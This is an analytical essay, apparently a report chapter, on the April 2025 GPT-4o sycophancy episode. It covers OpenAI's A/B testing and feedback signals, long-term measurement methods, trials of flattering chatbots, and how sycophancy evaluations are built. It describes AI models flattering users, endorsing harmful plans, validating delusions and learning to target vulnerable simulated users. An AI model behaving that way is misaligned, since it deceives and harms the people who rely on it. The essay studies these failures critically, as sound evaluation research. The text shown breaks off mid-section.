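Adding a new signal can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. Suppose the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the other signals have a combined weight of 0.5, so the primary signal supplies two thirds of the total. If developers add a thumbs signal with a weight of 0.5, the primary signal's share falls to half. When the two signals disagree, as they might about a response to a dull short story, the flattering answer is now more likely to get the higher reward.

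This explanation is plausible and fits the experiments in which training on approval changed a model's behaviour. But OpenAI published no ablation, which would have meant retraining the model without the thumbs signal, then without the memory changes, and so on, and giving every version the same test for sycophancy. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight versions, and OpenAI said there were more than three changes.

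Without those comparisons, nobody outside the company can say whether the thumbs signal would have caused the problem without the other changes. The role of memory is even less certain, because OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The system prompt may also have contributed. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects", according to Georgetown Law. An instruction to match the user's vibe could plausibly encourage agreement. But OpenAI's fuller account mentions the system prompt only as part of the fix.

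OpenAI wrote that its Sunday night prompt edit was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly. Even if the edit worked well, its success would not show that the old prompt had caused the flattery. The company removed the old instruction and added one against flattery at the same time, so the new instruction could have suppressed flattery that came from the weights. OpenAI could have tested this without retraining by running the new weights with the old instruction deleted and no replacement.

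Some of the evidence cited about the cause is about something else. Joanne Jang, who led the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, answered questions on Reddit hours after the rollback. Georgetown Law quotes her remark that "we didn't bake in enough nuance" as an admission about how the company used feedback, but VentureBeat connects it to earlier work on reducing hallucinations, which had led models to hedge compulsively. VentureBeat also reports that Jang acknowledged placing too much weight on short-term feedback, but that repeats OpenAI's explanation without testing it.

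OpenAI also described the thumbs data differently in its two accounts. On 29 April, the company presented the data as an ordinary part of how it shaped its models, and wrote that this time it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, it said it had added the thumbs signal in this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the data in another way, for example to choose training examples, but it did not explain this in either account.

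Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, argued that the affair was "far from just being a training methodology problem". A Georgetown Law brief points to the departure of many safety researchers in the previous year and to a Financial Times report, published two weeks before the update, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. The timing suggests a link, but the brief gives no evidence that these cuts affected the April update. More time for the existing safety tests would not have helped much, since none of them measured sycophancy.

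Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's second account to a good postmortem of a service outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality. After an outage, engineers can often confirm the cause by restoring the faulty change and seeing the system fail again. OpenAI could have tested its models similarly, and may have done so privately. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the disclosures but thought OpenAI should have shared more and had not learned enough of the right general lessons.

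### The New York Times investigation

In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries published a more detailed account of the decision. They had interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others who spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

They report that engineers built many new versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes. The company chose a handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety evaluations, then compared them in A/B tests with users. The clear winner was a version that staff called HH. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

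OpenAI did not mention rival candidates in its own account. They matter because choosing the best-liked of several models can select for flattery as well as quality. With five candidates in the earlier worked example, the winner would on average be 0.82 standard deviations more flattering than a typical candidate. The example is simplified, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the real finalists differed.

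OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among its A/B measures, which could include return visits, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told them that tracking usage was controversial when OpenAI began it in early 2023, because researchers asked why it would matter whether people used their work.

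Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, defended the practice, saying the company paid attention to whether users returned "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This is partly right, since people tend to return to useful tools, but users also came back more often to HH, which OpenAI withdrew within days. In the article, Wong does not dispute the description of how HH won.

#### Did anyone name the problem?

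The two accounts differ most on whether staff warned about sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that it "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing", because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the Model Behavior team, which Jang led, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. A team member told them the team had said that HH felt off. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

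These statements may be compatible. OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the Slack channel may have been part of those discussions rather than the formal testing of HH. The employees may also remember their concerns as more specific than they were because they now know what went wrong. Dated messages from the channel would settle the matter, but neither side has published any.

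How we judge the decision depends on what the testers reported. If they reported only a vague discomfort, OpenAI's main failure was that it had no test that could make the concern precise. If they told the decision-makers that the model was sycophantic, OpenAI released it despite a warning that it broke the company's own rules.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries are also more definite than OpenAI about the cause. They write that OpenAI's teams examined the ingredients of HH and "discovered the culprit", which was giving too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI had described several changes that may have contributed together. The company might have become more certain after 2 May, or the reporters might have simplified a less certain finding. The reporters describe no experiment that isolated the cause.

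#### The restored version

OpenAI told users that it had returned them to a version with "more balanced" behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, which OpenAI had released in late March and staff called GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

Altman's post on X supports them. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* quotes him as saying that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", so he must have meant the update before HH as well.

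Accounts disagree about which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies it as a version from November 2024. If so, OpenAI went back further than the Times reporters describe, perhaps to before the worst of the flattery. OpenAI's fuller account refers to "the previous GPT‑4o version", which fits GG better, but gives no date.

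If GG was the restored version, the new thumbs signal cannot fully explain ChatGPT's sycophancy, because GG was already sycophantic before the April changes. The signal might explain why HH was worse than GG. In March, Altman and other leaders had already received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the messages put this new behaviour "on our radar". OpenAI may have made the model more flattering over several updates, with HH as the first change large enough for the public to notice.

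HH was available for less than a week, whereas some users had long and harmful conversations with ChatGPT over the spring and summer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases do not show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, but HH cannot account for all of them, because most of the spring and summer came after OpenAI withdrew it.

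Journalists did little to test whether the rollback had worked. CNN (2025) asked the restored version whether it thought the reporter was a god, and it sensibly replied that no evidence supported this in a literal sense. But a single question would not reveal a failure that develops over a long conversation. One user quoted by Georgetown Law said that GPT-4o had begun to insist they were a divine messenger after an hour of conversation.

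Later lawsuits have so far added more allegations than evidence about this update. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that encourage users to trust it, but they have not proved this in court. Florida's earlier complaint criticises OpenAI's testing, but the passages that Fox Business describes in *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* concern the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024.

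### Which check would have stopped it?

A test for sycophancy seems the obvious answer, and OpenAI agreed. Such a test would have been easy to find, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and researchers had put suitable question sets online. Within days of the update, a developer named Tim Duffy built a new public test, syco-bench.

HH's flattery was also easy to notice. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wrote that people were talking about GPT-4o only because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". Even a test that missed subtle flattery might have caught HH, which praised the idea of a café serving soggy cereal.

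But a test does not stop a launch unless someone has decided what result is unacceptable. Poor scores for hallucination or deception did not usually delay a release, and OpenAI might have treated a poor sycophancy score the same way.

Comparing HH with GG could also have hidden the problem. Suppose GG endorsed 40 out of 100 bad ideas and HH endorsed 48. A rule that allowed up to ten more endorsements would have passed HH, even though both models endorsed far too many bad ideas. OpenAI would have needed a fixed limit to block HH, and GG, which it was already offering to the public, might have exceeded that limit too.

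Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, raised a similar doubt in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025). He wrote that the company should certainly have tested for sycophancy, but he asked what the tests would have shown. OpenAI could answer much of this question by running its newer sycophancy tests on HH and GG and publishing the scores.

A larger A/B test with the same measures would only have made OpenAI more certain that users liked HH.

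The best candidate is therefore the check OpenAI already had. Its expert testers noticed a problem before the launch, and the company needed only to act on what they said. It could have done so without rejecting the update on a feeling, by postponing the release for a few days and asking the testers to find out what was bothering them. They could, for example, have shown HH and GG a hundred terrible business plans and read the replies.

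If the testers had been wrong, a delay would have meant that users received a good update slightly late. In the invented example, the testers had about a one in three chance of being right, which was easily enough to justify a short delay for a product as widely used as ChatGPT.

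## Short-term approval and long-term benefit

OpenAI blamed the problems with its April 2025 update partly on short-term feedback. Measuring users' reactions for longer would catch some faults, but people can keep liking and using a chatbot that does them no good. A company therefore also has to decide what it is trying to measure.

### Approval, use, reflection and benefit

Suppose a bookkeeper has had a bad week and asks a chatbot whether she should quit her job and open a pottery studio. The chatbot calls the plan brave and drafts her resignation letter. A company could judge that answer in four ways:

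| Measure | When the company could know | What happens to the bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Approval now: does she like the answer as she reads it? | Within seconds | She clicks thumbs-up |
| Continued use: does she come back? | Over days or months | She returns daily for help with the studio, then for comfort as her savings run out |
| Satisfaction on reflection: does she still endorse the answer once she knows how things went and what kind of answer it was? | After months, if ever | She wishes the chatbot had raised some objections |
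| Benefit: is her life better than it would have been with a different answer? | Only by comparing people who got different answers | She is poorer and no happier than similar people who got more careful advice |

A response can also get poor short-term feedback and prove helpful later. If the chatbot had asked how long her savings would last, she might have clicked thumbs-down, stayed away for a month, and later been grateful.

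A delayed survey doesn't measure a user's satisfaction on reflection if she still doesn't know that the chatbot flattered her. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' discussions about ChatGPT, describes people who lost motivation and began to doubt their work when they realised that their confidence rested on flattery.

Even a well-informed user can misjudge whether advice helped her, because she can't see how her life would have gone with different advice. A bookkeeper who opens a studio on a chatbot's advice might blame the chatbot if a recession makes the studio fail, or she might love the studio so much that she never regrets losing her savings. People can also disagree about what counts as a benefit, and a researcher who measures her income may value her independence less than she does.

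### Why people come back

Return visits can reveal faults that users miss when they click thumbs-up. A bookkeeper will eventually stop using even a friendly chatbot if it keeps making arithmetic mistakes.

But people also return because a problem persists. Suppose one version of a chatbot solves 80% of users' problems in the first conversation and another solves 50%. If 30% of users with a solved problem come back within a week, compared with 60% of those still stuck, the better version has a return rate of 36% and the worse one 45%. (These figures are invented, and the result would reverse if users who were still stuck usually gave up.)

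Some users return to a chatbot out of habit or loneliness, or because it has stored months of personal details that they would have to explain again to a competing one. Retention therefore shows that people keep choosing the product, whatever their reasons.

### Measuring effects that take months to appear

A novelty effect is a response that fades as people get used to a change. For example, users may enjoy a chatbot's jokes until the jokes become repetitive. People can also resent a change at first and come to like it. A company can look for both effects by running a test for longer and plotting the difference between the arms over time. However, Microsoft's A/A tests showed that the first few days can show a false trend.

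Companies can also keep a long-running holdout group, a random set of users who don't receive changes for months or years. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis explains that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests a day and use a holdout group to measure the tests' cumulative effect. Because people can take a while to adjust their behaviour, Collis used Facebook's group to study how ads affect users' welfare.

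Keeping a holdout group on the first version of a chatbot would help to reveal a gradual drift towards flattery, because the company could compare that version with the tenth. But the group would miss safety fixes, and the company would have to pay to keep the old model running. If the company records only return visits, the comparison won't show whether a year of updates benefited users.

#### How Google measured what users learned

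Google's researchers worked out how to separate a change's immediate effect from its effect on users' habits. A search page with more ads earns more money at first because users have more to click on, but over time they may learn to ignore the ads, which the researchers call ads blindness. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that this learning depends on the quality of the ads people have already seen or clicked. Showing more ads lowers their average quality, according to *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the research.

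Running the A/B test for longer doesn't isolate this learning. The effect of learning is small compared with the immediate effect of extra ads, which shifts with the seasons and with other updates. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two better designs.

One method adds a "post-period" to the end of the test. For several months, Google shows one group more ads than the other. It then shows both groups the same pages, which makes the post-period an A/A test. If the first group now clicks on fewer ads, the difference must come from what those users saw before.

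A post-period gives no results until the treatment has ended. To track learning as it happened, Google also ran a "cookie-day" experiment. It used cookies, small files that let a website recognise a browser, to stand in for users. Each day, Google randomly picked a new set of users who otherwise saw the usual number of ads and showed them the heavier load for that day only. They saw the same pages as the long-term group but had not had time to get used to them, so the difference between the two groups showed how much the long-term group had learned so far.

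In ten such comparisons, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along roughly exponential curves. Here is an invented example. Extra ads raise revenue by 8% at first, but users gradually become 12% less likely to click. After t days, revenue as a multiple of its original level is:

1.08 × (1 − 0.12(1 − e^(−t/60)))

A two-week test would show an average gain of 6.6%. The gain would disappear after about 58 days, and the company would end up earning 5% less than before it added the ads.

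Based on its results, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business.

A chatbot company could use a post-period in the same way. After testing a warmer model on one group for three months, it could give both groups the same model and see whether the group that had used the warmer one now rated honest criticism lower. It would first have to decide whether to clear the chatbot's stored memories, because they could affect both the model's answers and the users' expectations.

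Google's users responded to bad ads by ignoring them, so the harm eventually reduced Google's own revenue. But a chatbot company may not get this warning, because a user who becomes attached to a flattering chatbot may keep paying for it. In that case, a longer test would only make the company more confident in the wrong version.

#### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Google's long-term studies usually lasted about three months, which is too long to wait before every launch. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore built a model to predict long-term effects from measures available early in a test. The surrogate index, a method from the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, generalizes this idea.

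The company first studies past users to learn how early measures, X, relate to a late outcome, Y. The early measures might be a user's ratings and return visits in the first week, and the late outcome might be whether the chatbot has helped the user after six months. The index is the average late outcome among past users with the same early measures:

S(x) = E[Y | X = x]

In a new A/B test, the company calculates this index for each user after a week. The difference between the two arms' averages is the predicted long-term effect.

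The prediction is right only if the new version affects the late outcome entirely through the early measures, so that users with the same early measures later do equally well, on average, whichever version they got. The relationship between the early measures and the late outcome must also be the same in the new test as in the past data. Random assignment doesn't guarantee either condition.

Flattery could easily break the first. Suppose that 60% of users who were satisfied in their first week later benefited, compared with 40% of the rest. A new version raises the share of satisfied users from 50% to 60%, so the index predicts that the share who benefit will rise from 50% to 52%. But if the new version pleased people by flattering them, perhaps only 55% of its satisfied users will benefit. The true share would then be 49%, one point lower than with the old version.

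The problem did not show up in past data because earlier versions had satisfied users in other ways. The company could add a separate measure of flattery to the index, or check its predictions with an occasional six-month study. But results from such studies accumulate slowly. Each of Google's long studies supplied one data point for its model, and Hohnhold and colleagues found that changes to the user interface were much harder to model than changes to the ads. Changes to a chatbot's personality may be at least as hard to model.

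### Trials that lasted weeks

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

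People spent 42% more time per day with the engaging voice than with text (6.16 minutes versus 4.35). A company that tracked time spent would have considered the voice the better product, but there is little evidence that it did people more good. In the March 2025 version of the paper, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users after the researchers adjusted for daily use. But the voices had increased daily use, and adjusting for something the treatment changed can create or hide a difference. The abstract of the revised paper reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions.

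People who chose to talk to ChatGPT for longer ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. People who were becoming lonelier may have used it more, so this doesn't show that the extra use harmed them. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

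#### A friendly chatbot over four weeks

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled a chatbot's friendliness more precisely. Most of them worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. They produced five versions of an open model using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it writes. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions and showed interest in a bond with the user, while the least relationship-seeking version was cold and formal.

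For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. The ratings use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was in the first session | 11 points higher |
| How engaging it was in the twentieth session | 4 points higher |
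| How helpful it was | No significant difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No difference (95% confidence interval: −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations) |
| Social health after four weeks | No significant difference (−0.02 to 0.10 standard deviations) |

This is a clear novelty effect. People gradually came to like the friendlier versions less and the colder ones more, by a little under 0.2 points per session in each case. At those rates, a test lasting one working week would have shown the friendlier versions about 10 points ahead, more than twice their lead at the end of the month.

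The friendlier versions became less engaging, but people grew sadder about parting from them. Kirk and colleagues call this a split between liking and wanting. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to like their chatbot less while wanting it more, and this was more common with the relationship-seeking versions. However, most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect an ordinary reluctance to say goodbye.

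The extremely friendly version put people off. A moderately friendly version was the most engaging, and it also produced the strongest attachment and desire for future companionship. A developer who adjusted friendliness to suit users' ratings would therefore move towards the level that made users most attached.

The narrow confidence interval for emotional health rules out all but a small average effect over the month, but a few vulnerable people could still have been seriously harmed, or an effect could take a year to appear. Also, the trial tested relationship-seeking, which is different from sycophancy.

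#### Three weeks of flattery

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used prompts to create sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o with the same tone. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to one of these versions or to no chatbot. Over three weeks, those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose situations in which agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

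Compared with the neutral group, people in the sycophantic group felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, and felt better afterwards. They also felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. A company therefore can't count on flattery losing its appeal within a few weeks.

The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but they didn't spend significantly less time with others. They were nearly as inclined to ask their chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. In the neutral group, the gap in favour of friends and family was 0.37 points larger on the seven-point scale.

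These effects are small, at about 0.2 standard deviations, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The sycophantic and neutral groups didn't differ significantly in intellectual humility, how understood they felt by other people, or emotional well-being, which were three of the study's four main outcomes.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite another trial with a similar result, reported by Luettgau and others in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*.

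#### Hidden benefits and longer studies

A chatbot's warmth can also help people without raising their ratings of it. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a six-week study of chatbots that coached people to exercise. The empathetic version tended to improve participants' step counts more, but empathy did not consistently change how they rated the chatbot. The result is tentative because eighteen participants did not complete all six weeks. If it is correct, a company that relied on ratings could remove warmth that helps users.

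Studies that follow people for longer usually lack random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and followed up about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, which the researchers linked to less contact with other people. But only 439 users answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for dropouts, but no correction can fully replace the missing answers. Some users may also have turned to AI companions because they were already becoming isolated.

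The randomised trials found no large average harm, but they also did not find the benefits that a company might expect from users' approval. The second result is more useful for launch decisions, because a version can increase engagement or make users feel more understood without measurably improving their lives.

### The case for giving people what they want

If the average harm is small, a developer needs a good reason to take away a chatbot that people like. Adults buy novels, beer and sports cars without having to prove that these improve their lives. Someone who wants encouragement after a bad day may already get enough criticism from friends, and she knows far more about her life than a product team does.

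The developer's idea of what benefits users may also be little more than its own taste. Staff who like dry, challenging answers can easily mistake that preference for concern about users. If they dismiss users' approval as unreliable, users can do little to correct them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* describes people who valued ChatGPT's validation, including some who used it for emotional support and connected its behaviour to principles of psychotherapy.

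OpenAI faced this objection in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI described the new model as "less effusively agreeable", according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Low's blog post *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025). Many users objected to its colder tone, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In a Reddit question-and-answer session, one user told him that the upgrade had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate".

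These users had a better basis for their preference than people in a typical A/B test because they knew GPT-4o well, could compare it with its replacement, and cared enough to explain what they had lost. OpenAI had removed something they valued without giving them a choice. Even if their attachment to the model was bad for them, ending it abruptly could also hurt them.

But the protests were short-term feedback too. People had used GPT-4o for months and GPT-5 for only a short time, and in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants came to like the colder versions more over four weeks. The protesters also chose to speak up, so their posts don't show how many users agreed. And because attachment can grow without improving well-being, the strength of their feelings doesn't show that GPT-4o was good for them.

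The autonomy objection works well for tone, because users can notice a chatbot's tone and decide whether they like it. It works less well for flattery, which usually depends on the user mistaking it for an honest opinion. The bookkeeper can sensibly choose a warm chatbot without agreeing to be told that her savings will last when they won't. A developer can respect her choice of tone and still insist on accurate answers.

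Offering a choice of personalities is therefore reasonable, but it won't necessarily reduce sycophancy. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people talked briefly with each of the three versions of GPT-4o, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but not more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. The versions had no labels, so we don't know how many people would still have chosen the sycophantic one if they had known which it was.

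OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option, which let attached users keep it without making it everyone's default. This was a fair compromise on tone, but it left those users exposed to a model with known problems. Only subscribers could choose the model, so OpenAI also stood to earn money from users' attachment to it.

### OpenAI's stated and reported goals

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on 4 August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cared about whether people left having done what they came for, instead of measuring success by time spent or clicks. It said that spending less time in ChatGPT was often a sign that the product had worked, and that ChatGPT would now suggest breaks during long sessions.

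In the same statement, OpenAI acknowledged that it also tracked return visits and said it hoped users who found ChatGPT helpful would subscribe long term. It said it had changed how it used feedback after the April rollback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It didn't explain how it would measure this, or what it would do if a new version raised return visits without making ChatGPT more useful.

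Commercial pressure soon increased. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the New York Times investigation, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October because of competition. Users were not connecting emotionally enough with GPT-5, and the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

In December, Sam Altman sent OpenAI staff a "code red" memo. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, Wall Street Journal, 2025) reports that he told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which it says include one-click feedback. In the longer text of the memo that Low reproduces, Altman gives an example of what he wanted: "we should be at the top of things like LM arena".

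Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) supports part of this account, citing its own sources for the memo and the memo's call for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. The quotations about user signals come from the Journal, which Newsday also cited for the memo's other aims, including speed, reliability and personalisation.

The Journal's report also explains why user signals appealed to OpenAI. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices, a method staff called "local user preference optimization". People who worked on the model said early versions trained heavily this way hardly improved on internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. Yet those versions did far better than expected on LM Arena's voting site. One person described the effect on daily active users as a "wow" bump.

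OpenAI had seen approval and use rise sharply without much improvement in the abilities it tested. The internal tests may have missed real improvements, such as clearer explanations or better emails, but some staff had warned that relying too heavily on user signals could make the model unsafe.

The memo and the August statement are partly compatible. OpenAI had openly said that it tracked return visits, so aiming for more daily users did not reverse its position. It could also train on user feedback while using other signals to limit flattery. But an LM Arena vote records which answer someone likes in the moment, and OpenAI had said in August that it wanted to look beyond immediate reactions.

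OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not become too powerful. A spokeswoman said the company balanced that feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, which let it make ChatGPT warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable". Her reported answer does not specify how much weight the company gives user approval relative to its other aims.

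## Offline evaluation of behaviour before release

An offline evaluation can measure flattery without relying on user feedback. The company decides in advance what a good answer would contain, then checks how often the candidate model gives one. However, the evaluation covers only the faults that someone at the company thought to look for.

### How a sycophancy test works

Many sycophancy tests compare a model's answers to the same question with and without a stated user opinion. If the answer changes when the opinion contains no new evidence, the change is probably due to sycophancy.

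Suppose the question is whether antibiotics help with a common cold. They don't, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. The developers write a neutral version of the question, one in which the user is sure antibiotics work, and one in which the user is sure they don't.

A model words its answers differently each time, so the developers collect 50 answers to each version. A grader model, which is a second language model with written scoring instructions, rates how strongly each answer supports the claim that antibiotics help. A score of 0 means that the answer firmly rejects the claim, and 10 means that it firmly endorses it. The results might look like this:

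| What the user adds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 |
| "I'm sure they work" | 2.1 |
| "I'm sure they don't work" | 0.3 |

The shift towards the mistaken user is 2.1 − 0.4 = 1.7 points. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 2.5, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 × √(2/50) = 0.5, so the shift is unlikely to be due to chance. The third version tests whether the model is moving towards the user's opinion or just reacting to an extra sentence.

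An average of 2.1 could mean that every answer became slightly vaguer, or that most stayed the same and the model fully agreed with the user's mistaken belief in a few. Developers therefore also need to count the answers that are wrong. They need hundreds of different questions, because they would learn little about how the model treats a mistaken belief about tax from another 50 answers about antibiotics.

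The grader may mistakenly score an answer that politely explains why people believe in antibiotics, and then corrects them, as agreement. The user's opinion may also bias the grader, so developers can give it only the neutral question and the answer. They should also compare a sample of its scores with human ratings.

Graders need a precise standard. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT enables unlimited chats on free accounts and upgrades to newer models*, OpenAI wanted the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol to offer "a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful", but two graders could easily disagree about when agreeing is useful. On 18 August, OpenAI updated its Model Spec to clarify how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, which gives developers a better basis for writing scoring instructions.

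The test also has to include users who are right, because otherwise a model that contradicted every user would get a perfect score. In some questions, the user should correct a real mistake or supply good evidence, and the model should lose points if it doesn't revise its answer.

### Caving, praise and harmful plans

The antibiotics question tests whether a model will give up a correct answer to agree with the user. A model could pass hundreds of such questions and still praise a user's mediocre poem as extraordinary.

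Excessive praise of a piece of writing, such as a poem, is harder to score because the writing has no correct grade. Developers can ask the model for feedback on the same poem twice, with the user claiming to have written it in one prompt and saying that a stranger wrote it in the other, and compare the responses. Papadatos and Freedman made a similar comparison by telling a model that the user liked or disliked each poem.

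But a model that praises every poem equally would show no shift between prompts. Similarly, if a chatbot supports a harmful plan by telling 70% of people to quit their jobs and open pottery studios, whether or not they sound committed to the idea, its sycophancy score is zero. Developers need an outside standard for these cases, such as the human advisers' verdicts that Cheng and colleagues used.

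A chatbot can also endorse a harmful plan without getting any facts wrong. It might tell the bookkeeper what a kiln costs and how to register a business, but not mention that her savings will last four months. A grader would have to check whether the answer raised the most serious risk and whether it encouraged her to go ahead anyway.

If a company combines these tests into one score, an improvement in one can hide a decline in another. Suppose an update reduces factual caving from 20% of answers to 5%, raises excessive praise from 30% to 40%, and leaves endorsement of harmful plans at 10%. The average improves from 20% to about 18%, although the model now flatters more writers. Something similar may have happened across the industry, since Queen and Zou found that newer models caved less but were more likely to match their praise to the user's preference.

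The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that, after users complained that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI made it use phrases like "good question" and "great start" more often. OpenAI said that internal tests showed no increase in flattery. This could be true if the tests measured agreement with false claims, or if OpenAI counted such phrases as ordinary courtesy. But a chatbot that uses these phrases often is praising people for very little.

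### What developers report

Since the April 2025 update, OpenAI has begun reporting results on sycophancy and several related behaviours. OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' summary of an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report.

A relative reduction doesn't show how much sycophancy remains, since the rate could have fallen from 15% to 5% or from 3% to 1%. The rate also depends on which answers OpenAI counted. An offline test usually contains prompts that are likely to cause failures, so a 5% failure rate on the test could mean a much lower rate in everyday use. A live measurement, which grades a random sample of real answers, estimates the everyday rate, but only after users have received those answers.

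The study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues measured harm in live use. Testing the model on a set of difficult prompts could not have shown how common the harm was, but could have exposed it before release.

OpenAI's other results mostly concern people in distress. In an October 2025 safety report, OpenAI wrote that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on a GPT-5 update that reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. According to Digital Trends, the company later consulted more than 80 licensed experts to design a benchmark that assesses whether a chatbot asks the right questions, recognises urgency and encourages people to seek human help. The benchmark also covers everyday conversations about stress and relationships, where flattery is more likely than an obviously dangerous answer.

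OpenAI also tested long simulated conversations about self-harm. Its newer models followed company policy in about 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Even at 99%, a conversation with 50 responses would have about a 39% chance of containing at least one failure if failures were independent. In practice, failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so fewer conversations would be affected, but those would contain more failures on average.

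Outside researchers have also found improvements. A study involving the City University of New York and King's College London reported that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that GPT-5.6 Sol did less to feed possible delusions or to make users depend on it in unhealthy ways. These results make it less likely that OpenAI merely trained its models to do well on its own tests.

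Published scores can also be wrong because of simple mistakes. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected the health results for GPT-6 Astra because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

### Simulating a release

A set of difficult prompts can show that a model sometimes misbehaves, but it is a poor guide to how often users will see that behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) introduced Deployment Simulation, a method for estimating how often this will happen. The full study is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. Two of the researchers, Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, had previously led the experiment in which a model learned to target vulnerable simulated users.

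The method has five steps:

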